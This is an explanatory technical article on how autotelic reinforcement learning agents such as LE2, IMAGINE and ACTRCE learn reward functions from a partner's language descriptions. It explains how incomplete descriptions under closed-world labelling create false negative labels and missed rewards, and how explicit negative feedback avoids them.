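# Incomplete partner descriptions and missed rewards in agents that learn language goals

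## How a partner's descriptions become rewards, and how successes get labelled as failures

An autotelic agent (from the Greek *auto*, self, and *telos*, end) is a learning program that chooses its own goals and judges for itself whether it has reached them. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020) places these agents at the intersection of reinforcement learning, in which programs learn from rewards by trial and error, and developmental robotics, which models how children acquire skills. Researchers build them hoping that a program without a fixed task will learn a wide range of skills, as a child does in play.

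Some of these agents learn goals from a social partner, either a person or another program, who watches an episode and describes in sentences what the agent achieved, such as "you grasp red cat". The agent adopts these sentences as goals and uses them to train a classifier that outputs whether a given goal sentence is achieved in a given state of the world. This classifier is the learned reward function and the agent's only source of reward.

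The partner's sentences therefore supply both the agent's goals and the data from which it learns to recognise success. Incomplete descriptions are mostly a problem for the second use. A partner may truthfully say that the agent grasped the red cat without adding that it grasped a living thing. Several systems record the unmentioned fact as a failure, and the agent may then miss a reward it earned because the reward function has learned from that label.

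### Goals, hindsight and classification

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes a state, takes an action and receives a number, the reward. Training adjusts the agent's policy, the rule that picks an action in each state, to increase the total reward. Goal-conditioned reinforcement learning gives the policy a second input, the goal, so that one network can practise reaching many goals. Each goal needs its own test of success. Engineers usually write these tests by hand, for instance one that measures the distance between a block and its target position.

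Writing a test for whether a goal has been reached is much harder when the goal is a sentence. *Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) gives the example "build an L-like shape from red blocks", which many different arrangements of blocks satisfy. A hand-written test would have to cover every instruction in the language and every possible state, which is laborious for a small language and infeasible for a natural one. This is why learning the test from examples is appealing.

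Hindsight relabelling means reusing an episode as practice for a goal it happened to achieve, even if the agent was pursuing a different one. Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, explain it with a hockey player whose shot misses the net on the right. The same movements would have scored if the net had been further to the right, so a learner can store them as a success for that goal. They tested this on a toy problem in which the agent flips one bit of a string at a time until the string matches a target. A standard algorithm solved the problem for strings of up to 13 bits without relabelling and up to 50 bits with it. Recent work such as *GCHR* (2025) still builds on this technique.

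Relabelling requires a test *f* for each goal, which returns 1 in states where the goal holds and 0 elsewhere, and a way to find, for any state, a goal that holds in it. Both are trivial when goals are positions of a puck. In a language-learning agent, the partner finds the goals that hold, and the learned reward function serves as the test. Relabelling an episode takes only one true sentence, so an incomplete description can be enough, but training the reward function also requires knowing which sentences were false.

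A binary classifier learns from examples marked 1 or 0 and outputs a probability *D* that a new example belongs with the 1s. A threshold, usually 0.5, turns this probability into a yes or a no. A common training loss is −log *D* for each example marked 1 and −log(1 − *D*) for each example marked 0. With no examples marked 0, a classifier could reach zero loss by outputting *D* = 1, a "yes", for everything. A partner who only describes what happened provides only examples marked 1, so the agent has to get examples marked 0 from somewhere else.

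### The learning loop

Two closely related systems share one answer. They are LE2, from Lair, Colas and colleagues (2019), in *Language Grounding through Social Interactions and Curiosity-Driven Multi-Goal Learning*, and IMAGINE, from Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020), in *Language as a Cognitive Tool to Imagine Goals in Curiosity-Driven Exploration*. Their loop runs as follows:

1. The agent picks a sentence from its list of known goals and acts for one episode. At the very start the list is empty and a random vector takes the place of a goal.
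2. The partner looks at the final state and states descriptions that are true of it.
3. Any sentence the agent has not met before joins the list.
4. The agent stores the final state together with each described sentence as an example of success, and together with every other sentence on its list as an example of failure.
5. From time to time the reward function trains on these examples. In IMAGINE this happens every 1,200 episodes.
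6. The policy trains on stored actions. The agent swaps goals from its list into past experience, the learned reward function returns a 1 or a 0 for each, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm does the rest.

The second half of step 4 is closed-world labelling, in which the agent labels a known goal as not achieved if the partner did not mention it. In the notation of Colas and colleagues, a final state *s* is a failure example for every goal in G<sub>known</sub> \ G<sub>SP</sub>(*s*), the known goals minus the described ones. The rule is sound if the partner is exhaustive, meaning that it gives every description in its repertoire that is true of the episode. LE2 and IMAGINE assume such a partner by default.

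Two features of the loop determine how much an omission affects training. First, closed-world labelling applies only to sentences already on the list, so a description that the partner has never used generates no label. Omissions cause problems when the partner uses a sentence on some occasions and leaves it out on others. Second, neither the partner nor anything else outside the agent checks the rewards in step 6, so errors in the reward function directly affect the policy's training.

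### One grasp, five true sentences

IMAGINE learns in Playground, a flat simulated world in which each scene holds three objects drawn from 32 types. The agent can move, grasp an object, and make animals and plants grow by bringing them supplies. A small grammar generates sentences for 256 achievable goals, using the verbs *go*, *grasp* and *grow*. A sentence can refer to an object by its type ("cat") or category ("animal", "living_thing"), with a colour or "any", or by its colour alone ("any red thing").

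Suppose an episode ends with the agent holding a red cat, and nothing has grown. Seven *grasp* sentences in the grammar are true of this state. The experimenters keep two of them, "grasp red animal" and "grasp any animal", out of the partner's repertoire to test generalisation later, which leaves five. This count excludes *go* sentences, such as "go bottom left", although the agent's position makes at least one of them true. All the sentences in the table are assumed to be on the agent's list already, and one false sentence is included for comparison.

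| Goal sentence | True of the episode? | Label if the partner states all five | Label if the partner states only "grasp red cat" |
|---|---|---|---|
| grasp red cat | yes | achieved | achieved |
| grasp any cat | yes | achieved | **not achieved** |
| grasp red living_thing | yes | achieved | **not achieved** |
| grasp any living_thing | yes | achieved | **not achieved** |
| grasp any red thing | yes | achieved | **not achieved** |
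| grasp green cat | no | not achieved | not achieved |

With the terse partner, four successes are recorded as failures, and they look the same in the data as the real failure in the last row. As long as the partner is accurate, every "achieved" label is correct, but the "not achieved" labels include both real failures and successes the partner didn't mention.

A terse partner who says only "Grasp red cat" has given the most informative of the five sentences, and anyone who knows English can derive the other four from it. The agent can't do this at first. It perceives an object's type, colour, size and position but not its category, so it has to learn from the partner's descriptions that cats count as living things. When the partner leaves out the other four sentences, the agent loses some of the evidence it would have used to learn what the words mean.

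Having partners describe everything would not clearly solve the problem, because selective descriptions can be useful. *Language as a Cognitive Tool* relies on the partner to point the agent towards interesting outcomes. *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents* (2021) likewise notes that IMAGINE's partner guides which goals the agent learns to represent by describing some interactions and not others. Teodorescu, Yuan and colleagues measured this effect in *A Song of Ice and Fire* (2023), using ScienceWorld, a text-based simulation where the agent had to learn to freeze and boil water. With a partner who named only relevant goals, the agent reached an average score of about 72. With a partner who named everything the agent achieved, it collected about 50,000 goals, many about containers inside other containers, and scored zero in runs that the researchers stopped halfway. The useful experience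 was still in memory, but the agent almost never replayed it.

A partner's omissions corrupt rewards only when the reward function is learned and the labelling rule treats unmentioned goals as failures. In ScienceWorld, by contrast, a goal counts as achieved when its exact words appear in the room description that the simulator prints. This string match is fixed rather than learned, so the partner's omissions can't affect the reward.

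### From a wrong label to a missed reward

The bold entries in the table are false negative labels, which are errors in the training data that mark a goal as "not achieved" when the agent achieved it. A missed reward is an error of the trained reward function, which returns zero for a goal the agent has achieved. Only the missed reward reaches the policy, and a false negative label does not always cause one.

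A well-trained classifier pools similar examples rather than memorising each label, so a wrong label matters only if there are enough others like it to push the output below the threshold. As an invented example, suppose that "grasp any red thing" is on the list, that the agent ends 20 of 1,000 episodes with a red object in its gripper, and that the partner mentions this in 4 of the 20. The mention rate, which is the probability that the partner states a description given that it is true, is then one in five, and the other 16 grasps are wrongly labelled as failures. If the classifier trains on these labels without correction and cannot tell the mentioned grasps from the unmentioned ones, its best estimate for a red object in the gripper is 4 in 20, or 0.2. That is below the threshold of 0.5, so every such grasp goes unrewarded.

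IMAGINE, however, rebalances its training data. Failures vastly outnumber successes for most goals, so the system makes 20% of the examples for each sentence in a training batch positive. Out of 100 examples for "grasp any red thing", 20 now come from the four grasps the partner mentioned. If the other 80 come evenly from the remaining 996 episodes, only one or two of them will be unmentioned grasps. The estimate for a red object in the gripper rises to about 0.94, so the agent gets the reward despite the sixteen wrong labels.

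This protection weakens as the agent improves. If the agent ends 400 of the 1,000 episodes with something red in its gripper, and the partner still mentions this at the same rate, about 28 of the 80 failure examples will be unmentioned successes. The estimate then drops to roughly 0.42, and the agent stops receiving the reward. This arithmetic is idealised. Real networks also share evidence between sentences with words in common, which may weaken the effect or spread it to other sentences.

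The agent can also miss rewards when no success has been wrongly labelled a failure. The reward function has few examples of a recently added goal, so it may fail to recognise when that goal is achieved, even if the partner describes everything. A reward of zero for a real success therefore doesn't by itself show that the partner left something out.

### A second source of the same error

The other source of false negative labels doesn't require a partner: some methods use the agent's own episodes as examples of failure. AGILE, the system from Bahdanau and colleagues, takes its positive examples from a fixed dataset of instructions paired with states that satisfy them. Its negative examples are states the agent visited, each paired with the instruction the agent was following at the time. This is a different choice of negative sampling, the rule for which pairs of state and goal serve as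 examples of failure. It does little harm early in training, when the agent nearly always fails, but later the agent succeeds more often and each success enters the data as a failure.

Żołna, Saharia and colleagues (2020), in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning*, describe the same problem in methods that train a classifier to tell an expert's episodes from the agent's and reward the agent for resembling the expert. Once the agent is good, its successful episodes look much like the expert's, but the classifier is still trained to tell them apart. Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, argue that the agent's episodes should be treated as an unlabeled mixture of successes and failures, not all labelled as failures. The goals that a partner doesn't mention are also such a mixture.

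These wrong labels do not always prevent an agent from learning well. On one of the simpler tasks that Żołna and colleagues tested, going to a named object in a single room, the uncorrected method reached a 98.7% success rate with 125,000 expert demonstrations. It did far worse with fewer. The success rate measures the policy rather than the reward function, but the policy could hardly have done so well if most rewards had been missing.

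In both settings the training set contains a true pair of state and sentence marked 0, and the loss is the same however the pair came to be marked that way. It therefore seems reasonable to use experiments on the second source to inform the first, with some limits. In the expert-based methods, the positive examples come from someone other than the agent, so the classifier can lower its loss by learning quirks of the expert that have nothing to do with success. It can't do this with a partner's examples, because the positive and negative ones both come from the agent's own episodes. The expert-based methods in their plain form also mark all of the agent's successes as failures, whereas a partner who omits some successes still credits others, and so keeps adding positive examples as the agent improves.

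A third difference is that a partner's omissions follow the partner's habits, while the wrong labels in the expert-based methods are concentrated wherever the policy succeeds. This may make the omissions worse. If a partner always says "red cat" and almost never says "living_thing", the errors are concentrated on a few sentences. If a partner mentions a grasp only when the object is large, the classifier can learn that grasping small things does not count as grasping.

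## LE2 and IMAGINE: agents built for a partner who mentions everything

In the main experiments with LE2 and IMAGINE, the partner is a program with a fixed list of sentences, and at the end of each episode it returns every sentence on the list that is true. The training data should therefore contain no false negative labels, so the results are a baseline for judging how much harm omissions would do. Colas and colleagues also ran IMAGINE with partners who gave much less feedback, but those runs are weaker evidence about omissions than they seem.

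### LE2: a robot arm and 51 sentences

Lair and colleagues tested LE2 in a flat simulated world where the agent controls a robot arm with three joints and a gripper. The scene contains two sticks, and each stick lets the arm pick up a particular object, such as a magnet. The partner's list has 51 sentences, from "Shift the hand to the right" to "Move the magnet to the bottom right area".

These sentences overlap a lot. An arm that has carried the magnet to the bottom right has probably also grasped the magnet, grasped and moved the stick, and shifted its hand to the right and down. A complete description could take ten or more sentences. A program can easily produce one after every episode, but it is hard to imagine a person doing so for thousands of episodes.

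LE2's reward function is a random forest, a collection of decision trees that vote on whether the agent has achieved the goal. Its inputs are the current state, the change since the start of the episode, and a list of numbers representing the sentence. LE2 computes these numbers by averaging ready-made word vectors from the language model GloVe, so the agent starts with some information about which words are similar.

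Lair and colleagues say closed-world labelling is justified because the partner's descriptions are complete. For some goals, up to 95% of the resulting examples were failures. The researchers therefore sampled the training data so that each goal had a similar share and, where possible, at least 20% of the examples were successes.

To find out how learning the reward function affects performance, Lair and colleagues compared LE2 with an agent that received the true rewards, which reached an average success rate of up to 98% over the 51 goals. LE2 learned the easier half of the goals just as quickly, then fell behind, but eventually mastered almost all of them. Lair and colleagues attribute the delay to inaccurate predictions by the reward function early in training. Wrong labels can't explain it, because the partner mentioned everything. A partner who left things out might lengthen the delay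 or stop the agent from catching up, but we can't tell which from this comparison.

The researchers also tracked recall, the share of real successes that the reward function recognises; the rest are missed rewards. When they pooled all the goals, recall and the other accuracy measures looked nearly perfect from the beginning. When they averaged the measures across individual goals, the reward function took about 80,000 episodes to become almost perfect. A good overall score can therefore hide goals for which the agent is rarely rewarded. This would be a particular concern if the partner mostly omitted the same few sentences. Lair and colleagues warn that the agent could get stuck if the reward function doesn't quickly become accurate on newly discovered goals.

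The LE2 team planned to extend it to a partner who is sometimes absent or gives only partial descriptions. An overlapping team took up both ideas in IMAGINE the following year, but handled partial descriptions only in a limited form.

### What IMAGINE assumes about its partner

Colas and colleagues gave IMAGINE's partner three default properties: *precision* (its descriptions are accurate), *exhaustiveness*, and *full presence* (it is always available). They later relaxed the last two.

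Of the 256 achievable goals, the researchers reserved 64 for testing and never let the partner describe them. The partner can therefore use only 192 sentences, and its descriptions are exhaustive only for the goals those sentences cover.

The partner also prepares the scene. After the agent chooses a goal, the partner supplies the objects needed to reach it and adds random ones as distractions. The partner therefore knows the agent's goal, but its descriptions do not depend on it. According to *Towards Teachable Autotelic Agents*, the partner in these experiments only describes what the agent does and gives it no direct incentive to pursue one goal over another. An exhaustive partner will still mention that the agent reached its chosen goal, but a less talkative one might describe something else, and closed-world labelling would then record the success as a failure.

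### How the reward function judges a scene

IMAGINE's reward function examines the three objects in the scene one at a time:

1. A language encoder, which is a network that reads the sentence word by word, turns the goal into 100 numbers.
2. A small network turns these numbers into a set of weights between 0 and 1, one for each feature of the scene that the reward function might use.
3. For each object, the agent multiplies the features by these weights. The features describe the object, the agent's body, and how both have changed since the start of the episode.
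4. A single shared network gives each object a score between 0 and 1.
5. The reward is 1 if at least one score is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise.

The last step is a logical "or", which the researchers implemented as a small network trained beforehand, so that the rest of the system could learn from errors in the final answer.

Suppose the goal is "grasp any living_thing" and the scene contains a lamp, a table and a red cat in the gripper. The agent should get its reward because of the cat's score. If the scene is wrongly labelled "not achieved", training lowers the scores of all three objects, including the cat's. The same network scores every object in every scene, so this also lowers the scores of other grasped cats, and probably of other grasped animals. Sharing one network lets the agent learn from relatively few examples, but it spreads the effects of wrong labels as well as correct ones.

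The object-wise reward function works well when labels are complete. Colas and colleagues compared it with a network that takes in the whole scene, training both on 50,000 recorded episodes. They used the F1-score, which is high only if a classifier recognises most real successes and gives few undeserved rewards. The object-wise network scored 0.98 on the partner's sentences and 0.64 on the test sentences, while the other network scored 0.60 and 0.22. They judged 0.60 too low to support learning a policy. With the object-wise reward function, the full IMAGINE agent succeeded in 95% of its attempts at the partner's goals. These figures suggest that learning a policy requires a fairly accurate reward function, although an F1-score doesn't separate missed rewards from false positives.

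Unlike LE2, IMAGINE learns its representation of sentences from scratch, using the same labels as the reward function. The policy also uses this representation. A wrong label usually affects the policy only by causing a missed reward, but in IMAGINE it could also distort the representation of the goal that the policy receives.

### Which sentences can become failures

IMAGINE also practises goals that the partner has never mentioned. To create them, it finds pairs of known sentences that differ by one word and treats the differing words as interchangeable. For example, "grasp red lion" and "grow red lion" let it swap *grasp* and *grow*, so it can turn "grasp green tree" into "grow green tree". From all 192 of the partner's sentences, this procedure generates 136 new ones, of which 56 are among the 64 test goals. The other 80 are impossible, such as "grow red lamp", or meaningless, such as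 "go bottom top".

The agent never records a failure for a sentence it imagines or for a test goal it doesn't imagine, because neither is on its list of known goals. When an episode ends with the agent holding a red cat, the partner doesn't say that "grasp any animal" is true, but the agent doesn't wrongly record that goal as a failure.

IMAGINE's main result depends on this. The partner tells the agent about growing animals, which need food or water, but never about growing plants, which need water. At first the agent brings plants food and water equally often. Once it starts practising imagined goals such as "grow any plant", it brings water more often, because the reward function detects plant growth even though the partner has never described it. Across all test goals, agents that imagined goals had a success rate of 0.76, compared with 0.51 for agents that did not. If the agent had counted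 every sentence it could form as a failure unless the partner mentioned it, each plant it grew would have been recorded as a failure to grow a plant, and the reward function would probably have learned to give no reward for growing plants. The drawback of leaving these sentences unlabelled is that the agent gets no direct evidence that lamps can't grow, and it does try to grow furniture.

This protection ends quickly for the partner's own sentences, because agents heard all of them within the first few epochs of 600 episodes each. After that, every episode produces a label for each of the 192 sentences. In the red cat example, an exhaustive partner would produce a handful of successes and around 185 failures.

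A partner that says "grasp any living_thing" once may therefore do more harm than one that never says it. Sentences the partner never uses can also be affected, because they share words with sentences it does use. For example, wrong labels for "grasp any living_thing" could affect the reward function's output for "grasp any animal".

### How IMAGINE stores and samples failures

Colas and colleagues describe the agent's memory as storing successes and inferring failures. Their pseudocode is consistent with this, since after each episode the agent adds to memory only the final state and the sentences the partner stated. The agent must then infer the failures, either immediately or when it later assembles a training batch.

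With an exhaustive partner, the timing doesn't affect whether the labels are correct. If the partner first says "grasp any living_thing" in episode 5,000, all 4,999 earlier episodes are valid examples of failure, because the partner would have mentioned any success. If the partner leaves things out, however, some of those episodes may be successes. An agent that infers failures later would mislabel them, while an agent that fixed its labels at the end of each episode would not, because it hadn't yet heard the sentence. The published description is compatible with both methods.

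Each training batch has 512 examples and includes every known sentence at least once. With 192 sentences, that averages fewer than three examples per sentence, so the target of 20% successes can only hold on average over many batches. An update can run for up to 100 batches, or roughly 270 examples per sentence, of which a little over 50 are successes. For a sentence that the partner rarely states, these would have to be the same few successes repeated many times.

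The agent stops an update early if the F1-score on held-out recent episodes has not improved for ten rounds. This is a sensible way to avoid overtraining when the labels are complete. If the partner's descriptions are incomplete, the held-out labels would presumably have the same gaps as the training labels, since the agent has no other source. Correctly recognising an unmentioned success would then lower a reward function's F1-score, so the check would favour versions that predict what the partner tends to mention.

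### The runs with less feedback

Colas and colleagues tested four kinds of reduced feedback, with five runs of each. They compared the agent's success rate on the test goals with that of an agent that had an exhaustive, always-present partner but could not imagine goals. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of how many labels the agent receives once it knows all 192 sentences, assuming that it learns only from episodes where the partner speaks and, in the last two rows, only from the statements themselves.

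| Partner | Success on test goals, against the agent with full feedback and no imagination | Labels per episode, averaged over training |
|---|---|---|
| Exhaustive, present in a random 10% of episodes | about the same | 19 |
| Exhaustive, present only in the first 10% of episodes | significantly better | 19 |
| One true and one false description in every episode | about the same | 2 |
| One true and one false description in half the episodes | about the same | 1 |

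The comparison changes both feedback and imagination, because the agents with reduced feedback could imagine goals and the agent they were compared with could not. With complete feedback, imagination raised the success rate from 0.51 to 0.76. An agent with less feedback that only matches the lower figure has therefore lost most of the gain from imagination. "About the same" is also imprecise with so few runs. If results varied as much as in the main experiments, where the standard deviation was about 0.1, a real difference of 0.1 could easily go undetected.

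Even so, the agents needed impressively little feedback. They did reasonably well with one or two labels per episode, compared with 192 in a full set. The early-feedback result is also encouraging for anyone who hopes to use human partners. The partner was present for fewer than 10,000 of about 96,000 training episodes, and the agent relied on its own reward function for the rest. Colas and colleagues compare this with children needing less attention as they grow up. They did not report a direct test of early against scattered feedback, so the evidence that early feedback is better is only indirect.

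These runs are much less informative about missed rewards. An absent partner differs from one who is present but silent, because an agent that knows nobody was watching can leave the episode out of the reward function's training data. Applying closed-world labelling to these episodes would be a serious mistake, because every goal on the list would count as a failure, whatever the agent had done. The results make it unlikely that the agents did this, though Colas and colleagues do not say so explicitly.

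The runs with two descriptions come closer to testing incomplete descriptions, since the partner watches the episode and leaves most of the truth unsaid. But the partner uses one of its two statements to tell the agent explicitly about a goal it did not achieve. This would add little if the agent still treated every unmentioned goal as a failure, because it would normally have counted that goal as a failure anyway. The agent therefore probably learned from the two statements and ignored the other sentences. If so, all its labels were correct, and the experiment tested whether it could learn from fewer labels rather than from wrong ones.

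The choice of measure is a further limitation. Success on the test goals shows how well the agent generalises to sentences that the partner never uses, and closed-world labelling never generates labels for those sentences. Recall on the partner's own sentences would have measured missed rewards more directly. Colas and colleagues also measured exploration by counting how often the agent performed certain interactions over 600 episodes, whether or not it was trying to. They used this count to study imagination but not reduced feedback.

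They conclude that agents can learn from a relatively small number of descriptions, and that this opens the way to using descriptions from people. The first conclusion seems right, but the second assumes that people will also say what the agent failed to do, or that the agent has some other safe source of negative examples.

### What would happen if the partner gave only one true description

We can estimate what would have happened without the explicit negative. Suppose the partner states one true sentence per episode and the agent keeps using closed-world labelling. As in the earlier example with red objects, assume the classifier can't distinguish mentioned successes from unmentioned ones, and that it learns each sentence separately.

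Let *p* be the share of episodes in which the agent achieves a goal, and *m* the mention rate. Among the episodes where the partner does not mention the goal, the share that are really successes is

*q* = *p*(1 − *m*) / (1 − *pm*).

IMAGINE's batches contain 20% mentioned successes and 80% supposed failures, so the classifier's estimate for a real success is 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8*q*). This falls below the threshold of 0.5 when *q* is greater than one quarter, which is the same as

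*p* > 1 / (4 − 3*m*).

If the partner mentions the goal half the time, the agent starts missing rewards once it achieves the goal in more than 40% of episodes. If the partner mentions it one time in six, this threshold drops to about 29%. The threshold never falls below 25%, however rarely the partner mentions the goal, as long as there are some successes to fill the 20%.

Most of IMAGINE's goals would stay well under these limits. With 192 goals to choose from, the agent will rarely end an episode holding a cat, so "grasp any cat" should be safe. But "grasp any living_thing" is not, because 78 of the partner's 192 sentences can be achieved only by grasping an animal or a plant. An agent that picks among the sentences at random and succeeds 95% of the time would end about 39% of its episodes holding a living thing. When it holds a red cat, at least six of the partner's sentences are true,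 so a partner who picks one of them at random will say "grasp any living_thing" at most one time in six. The estimate is then about 0.42, and the agent gets no reward.

The error would probably persist. Even if the agent stopped pursuing "grasp any living_thing", it would still grasp cats and roses while pursuing more specific goals, and most of these grasps would count as further failures at the general goal. A partner who prefers specific descriptions would make this worse.

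These numbers are only a guide. The memory also contains early episodes in which the agent rarely succeeded, which would delay the problem. More importantly, IMAGINE's network shares what it learns between sentences, so correct labels for "grasp any cat" might partly make up for wrong ones for "grasp any living_thing". An experiment could settle this with fairly little work by removing the explicit negative from the existing set-up and measuring recall for each sentence.

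### A later partner who chooses what to mention

In later work from the same group, Teodorescu and colleagues dropped the requirement that the partner describe everything. Their partner lists the achieved goals it considers relevant, so the list may be incomplete. They also tested an agent that received the 14 relevant goals from the start but no descriptions of what it had achieved. It did nearly as badly as the agent whose partner named everything, scoring about 4, compared with 72 for the agent with a selective partner. The agent without descriptions also used a simpler memory, which may explain part of the difference.

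This partner has a fixed set of relevant goals and states each one whenever the agent achieves it, at any point in the episode. Its mention rate is therefore 1 for relevant goals and 0 for all others. IMAGINE's partner does the same with its 192 sentences. Even if Teodorescu and colleagues had used a learned reward function with closed-world labelling, their partner would have caused no false negatives, because the goals it left out would never have joined the agent's list.

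A person is more likely to be selective in the other sense, using a sentence on one occasion and omitting it on the next. Neither the ScienceWorld experiments nor IMAGINE's reduced-feedback runs combine such a partner with an agent that treats silence as failure.

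## ACTRCE: teachers who also say what was not achieved

If a partner names some of the agent's failures, the agent no longer has to infer them from the partner's silence. Chan, Wu and colleagues (2019) built ACTRCE, short for "augmenting experience via teacher's advice", on this idea. Its teachers are programs that read the simulator's internal state and describe each episode in a sentence.

ACTRCE is not an autotelic agent, because the environment assigns the instruction for each episode. It also has no learned reward function and trains its policy directly on the rewards that come with the teachers' advice, so the experiments can't measure missed rewards. But the same advice could be used to train a reward function, and it would contain no false negative labels.

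### How advice becomes experience

Suppose the instruction is "Go to the armor" and the agent walks to a blue torch instead. A teacher sees the final state and gives the advice "Go to blue torch". The agent then stores a copy of the whole episode with this sentence as the instruction and a reward of 1 at the end. This is hindsight relabelling with sentences as goals. Roboticists still use it. The method in *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) credits a robot's attempt to the instruction it accomplished rather than the one it received.

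A single state can satisfy several descriptions. If the blue torch is also the largest blue object in the room, reaching it also satisfies "Reach the largest blue object", a description that Chan and colleagues assign to a second teacher. Each piece of advice adds another copy of the episode to memory, so one walk to the torch can count as practice for several goals.

Another teacher names a goal that the agent did not achieve, such as "Go to the armor". The agent stores a copy of its experience with that sentence and a reward of 0, as an explicit negative example.

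### Why the agent needs failures

Chan and colleagues say that training needs negative experience. A network trained only on rewarded copies has the same problem as a classifier with no examples marked 0. It could fit those copies by predicting a reward for touching any object, whatever the instruction, and the agent would learn to walk to the nearest object.

ACTRCE doesn't report a run without the teacher who names failures, so we don't know how much that teacher contributes. Failed episodes stored under their original instructions would also supply negative examples. The published pseudocode stores only the copies labeled with the teachers' advice, but in some experiments the advice stops early. After that, the agent would have had nothing new to learn from unless it also stored the originals.

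*RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence. The team trained a vision-language model to score videos of robot episodes from 1 to 5 for progress on a written instruction. Most of the videos showed successes, so they created failures by cutting videos short and by pairing videos with instructions the robot had not carried out. The model's average error was 0.845 points with these added failures and 1.450 without them. But on videos from the one robot platform that already supplied real failures, the error was about 0.80 either way. Negative examples seem to help mainly in the kinds of situation they cover.

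### Optimistic, knowledgeable and discouraging teachers

Chan and colleagues compared different groups of teachers in KrazyGrid World, a 9 × 9 grid with three coloured goal tiles and several lava tiles. An episode ends when the agent steps on a goal or on lava, or after 25 moves. The instructions only ever ask for a goal tile, such as "Reach red goal". The researchers defined three types of teacher:

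- An optimistic teacher gives advice only when the agent reaches a goal tile.
- A knowledgeable teacher also describes unwanted outcomes, such as "Reach blue lava".
- A discouraging teacher names a goal tile that the agent did not reach.

ACTRCE paired the discouraging teacher with each of the other two, the optimistic and the knowledgeable. With three lava tiles, both pairs worked well. With six, the agent with the optimistic teacher succeeded 63% of the time after 32 million frames, compared with 80% for the agent with the knowledgeable one. An agent without advice learned nothing on either grid. These figures come from only two runs per condition, but it is plausible that the optimistic teacher did worse because more lava means more episodes for which it gives no advice.

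When the optimistic teacher stays silent, the agent loses practice but doesn't receive wrong labels. Even practice at unwanted goals was useful. Agents that first trained for five million frames with advice only about unwanted outcomes later learned to reach the goal tiles faster, presumably because they had already learned to steer.

This seems to conflict with the ScienceWorld result, where the agent failed when its partner named everything. The number of goals may explain the difference, since this version of KrazyGrid World has only eight possible sentences.

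### How little advice is enough

The researchers also reduced the amount of advice in ViZDoom, a simulator based on the shooting game Doom. The agent saw the room in first person and received instructions such as "Go to the green torch". It trained on 56 instructions and was tested on 15 new ones. The table shows success rates in a room with seven objects.

| When the teachers gave advice | Training instructions | New instructions |
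|---|---|---|
| Throughout training | 80% | 76% |
| First 10% of frames | 75% | 74% |
| First 1% of frames | 73% | 66% |
| Never | 8% | 6.5% |

A small amount of early advice clearly helps a lot. But after the advice stops, the simulator can still reward the agent correctly for following its assigned instruction. An autotelic agent would have only its learned reward function, so IMAGINE's early-feedback run is a closer test of whether such an agent can keep learning without feedback.

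### Why silence does no harm here

In ViZDoom, the teacher who describes successes picks just one of the instructions that fit the object the agent reached. Leaving out the others creates no false negative labels, because the agent doesn't treat unmentioned goals as failures.

The same rule would work for the red cat in Playground. If the partner says that the agent grasped a red cat but not a green cat, the reward function gets one example of success and one of failure. "Grasp any living_thing" and the other goals that were achieved but not mentioned get no label. In general, if *P*(*s*) is the set of goals the partner says were achieved in state *s*, and *N*(*s*) is the set it says were not, the agent gets no labels for the goals in G<sub>known</sub> \ (*P*(*s*) ∪ *N*(*s*)). Closed-world labelling would label all of these goals 0.

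When an accurate partner also gives explicit negatives, the mention rate does not affect whether labels are correct. In the earlier formula, *q*, the share of supposed failures that are really successes, becomes zero. The classifier's estimate for a real success is therefore 0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0) = 1, no matter how good the agent becomes or how little the partner says. IMAGINE's runs with one true and one false description probably worked this way.

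Even when the teacher is a program, it has to check that the failures it names are accurate. The ViZDoom teacher picks an object that the agent didn't reach and an instruction that describes it, then checks that the instruction doesn't also describe the object the agent did reach. If the agent reached a blue torch and the teacher picks a red one, "Go to the torch" describes both. Using that instruction as a failure would create the kind of wrong label that explicit negatives are meant to avoid.

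With so few negative examples, the reward function is more likely to make the opposite error, rewarding the agent for goals it has not achieved. Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, point out that reinforcement learning amplifies such false positives because the policy learns to reach the states that the classifier wrongly rewards.

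### Choosing which failures to name

When IMAGINE's agent grasps a red cat, nearly all of the partner's sentences are false, but most of the false ones make poor negative examples. Telling the agent that it did not "grow green tree" teaches it almost nothing about what counts as a cat. "Grasp green cat" is more useful because it differs from the truth only in colour.

Near misses are also riskier because the altered sentence may still be true, as when "grasp red cat" becomes "grasp red animal". *CounterAlign* (2026), which presents a method for training robots on altered instructions, favours near misses over easy mismatches but warns that treating every altered instruction as a failure would add systematic label noise.

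In *Unsupervised Selection of Negative Examples for Grounded Language Learning*, Pillai and Matuszek (2018) trained classifiers for words that people had used to describe 72 objects, including food and toy blocks. As negative examples for a word, they took the objects whose descriptions were least similar to those of the positive examples. This worked better than choosing at random or using all the other objects, although both alternatives did fairly well. Very different objects are unlikely to be positive examples mislabelled as negative, but they give the classifier little information about borderline cases.

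A human partner could probably pick good near misses, but people rarely mention failures unprompted. In *Pragmatic factors in image description*, van Miltenburg, Morante and Elliott (2016) searched two large collections of image descriptions for words such as "not" and "without", and found them in 0.56% of descriptions in one collection and 0.54% in the other. At that rate, 10,000 descriptions would contain about 56 negations, or fewer than one for every three of IMAGINE's sentences. Nearly a third of the negations in the first collection were about people without shirts, so they would also be unevenly spread.

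People mostly use negation when something contradicts their expectations, so someone watching a robot might say "you missed the cup" fairly often, and this would describe a useful near miss. But the person has to know what the robot was trying to do. An autotelic agent chooses its own goals, so the person can only guess them unless the agent announces them.

### Asking about one chosen goal

The agent could instead ask about a particular goal, such as "Did I grasp a living thing?", so the partner no longer has to decide what to mention. The answer gives the agent either an example of success or an explicit negative for that goal, and every other goal stays unlabelled.

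Thomason, Sinapov and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Multi-Modal Grounded Linguistic Semantics by Playing "I Spy"*, used questions like this in a guessing game between a robot and 42 people. When a person described an object, the robot gained only positive examples of the words they used. It got negative examples by asking, after its own turn, whether the person would use up to five particular words for an object, partly favouring words it was unsure about.

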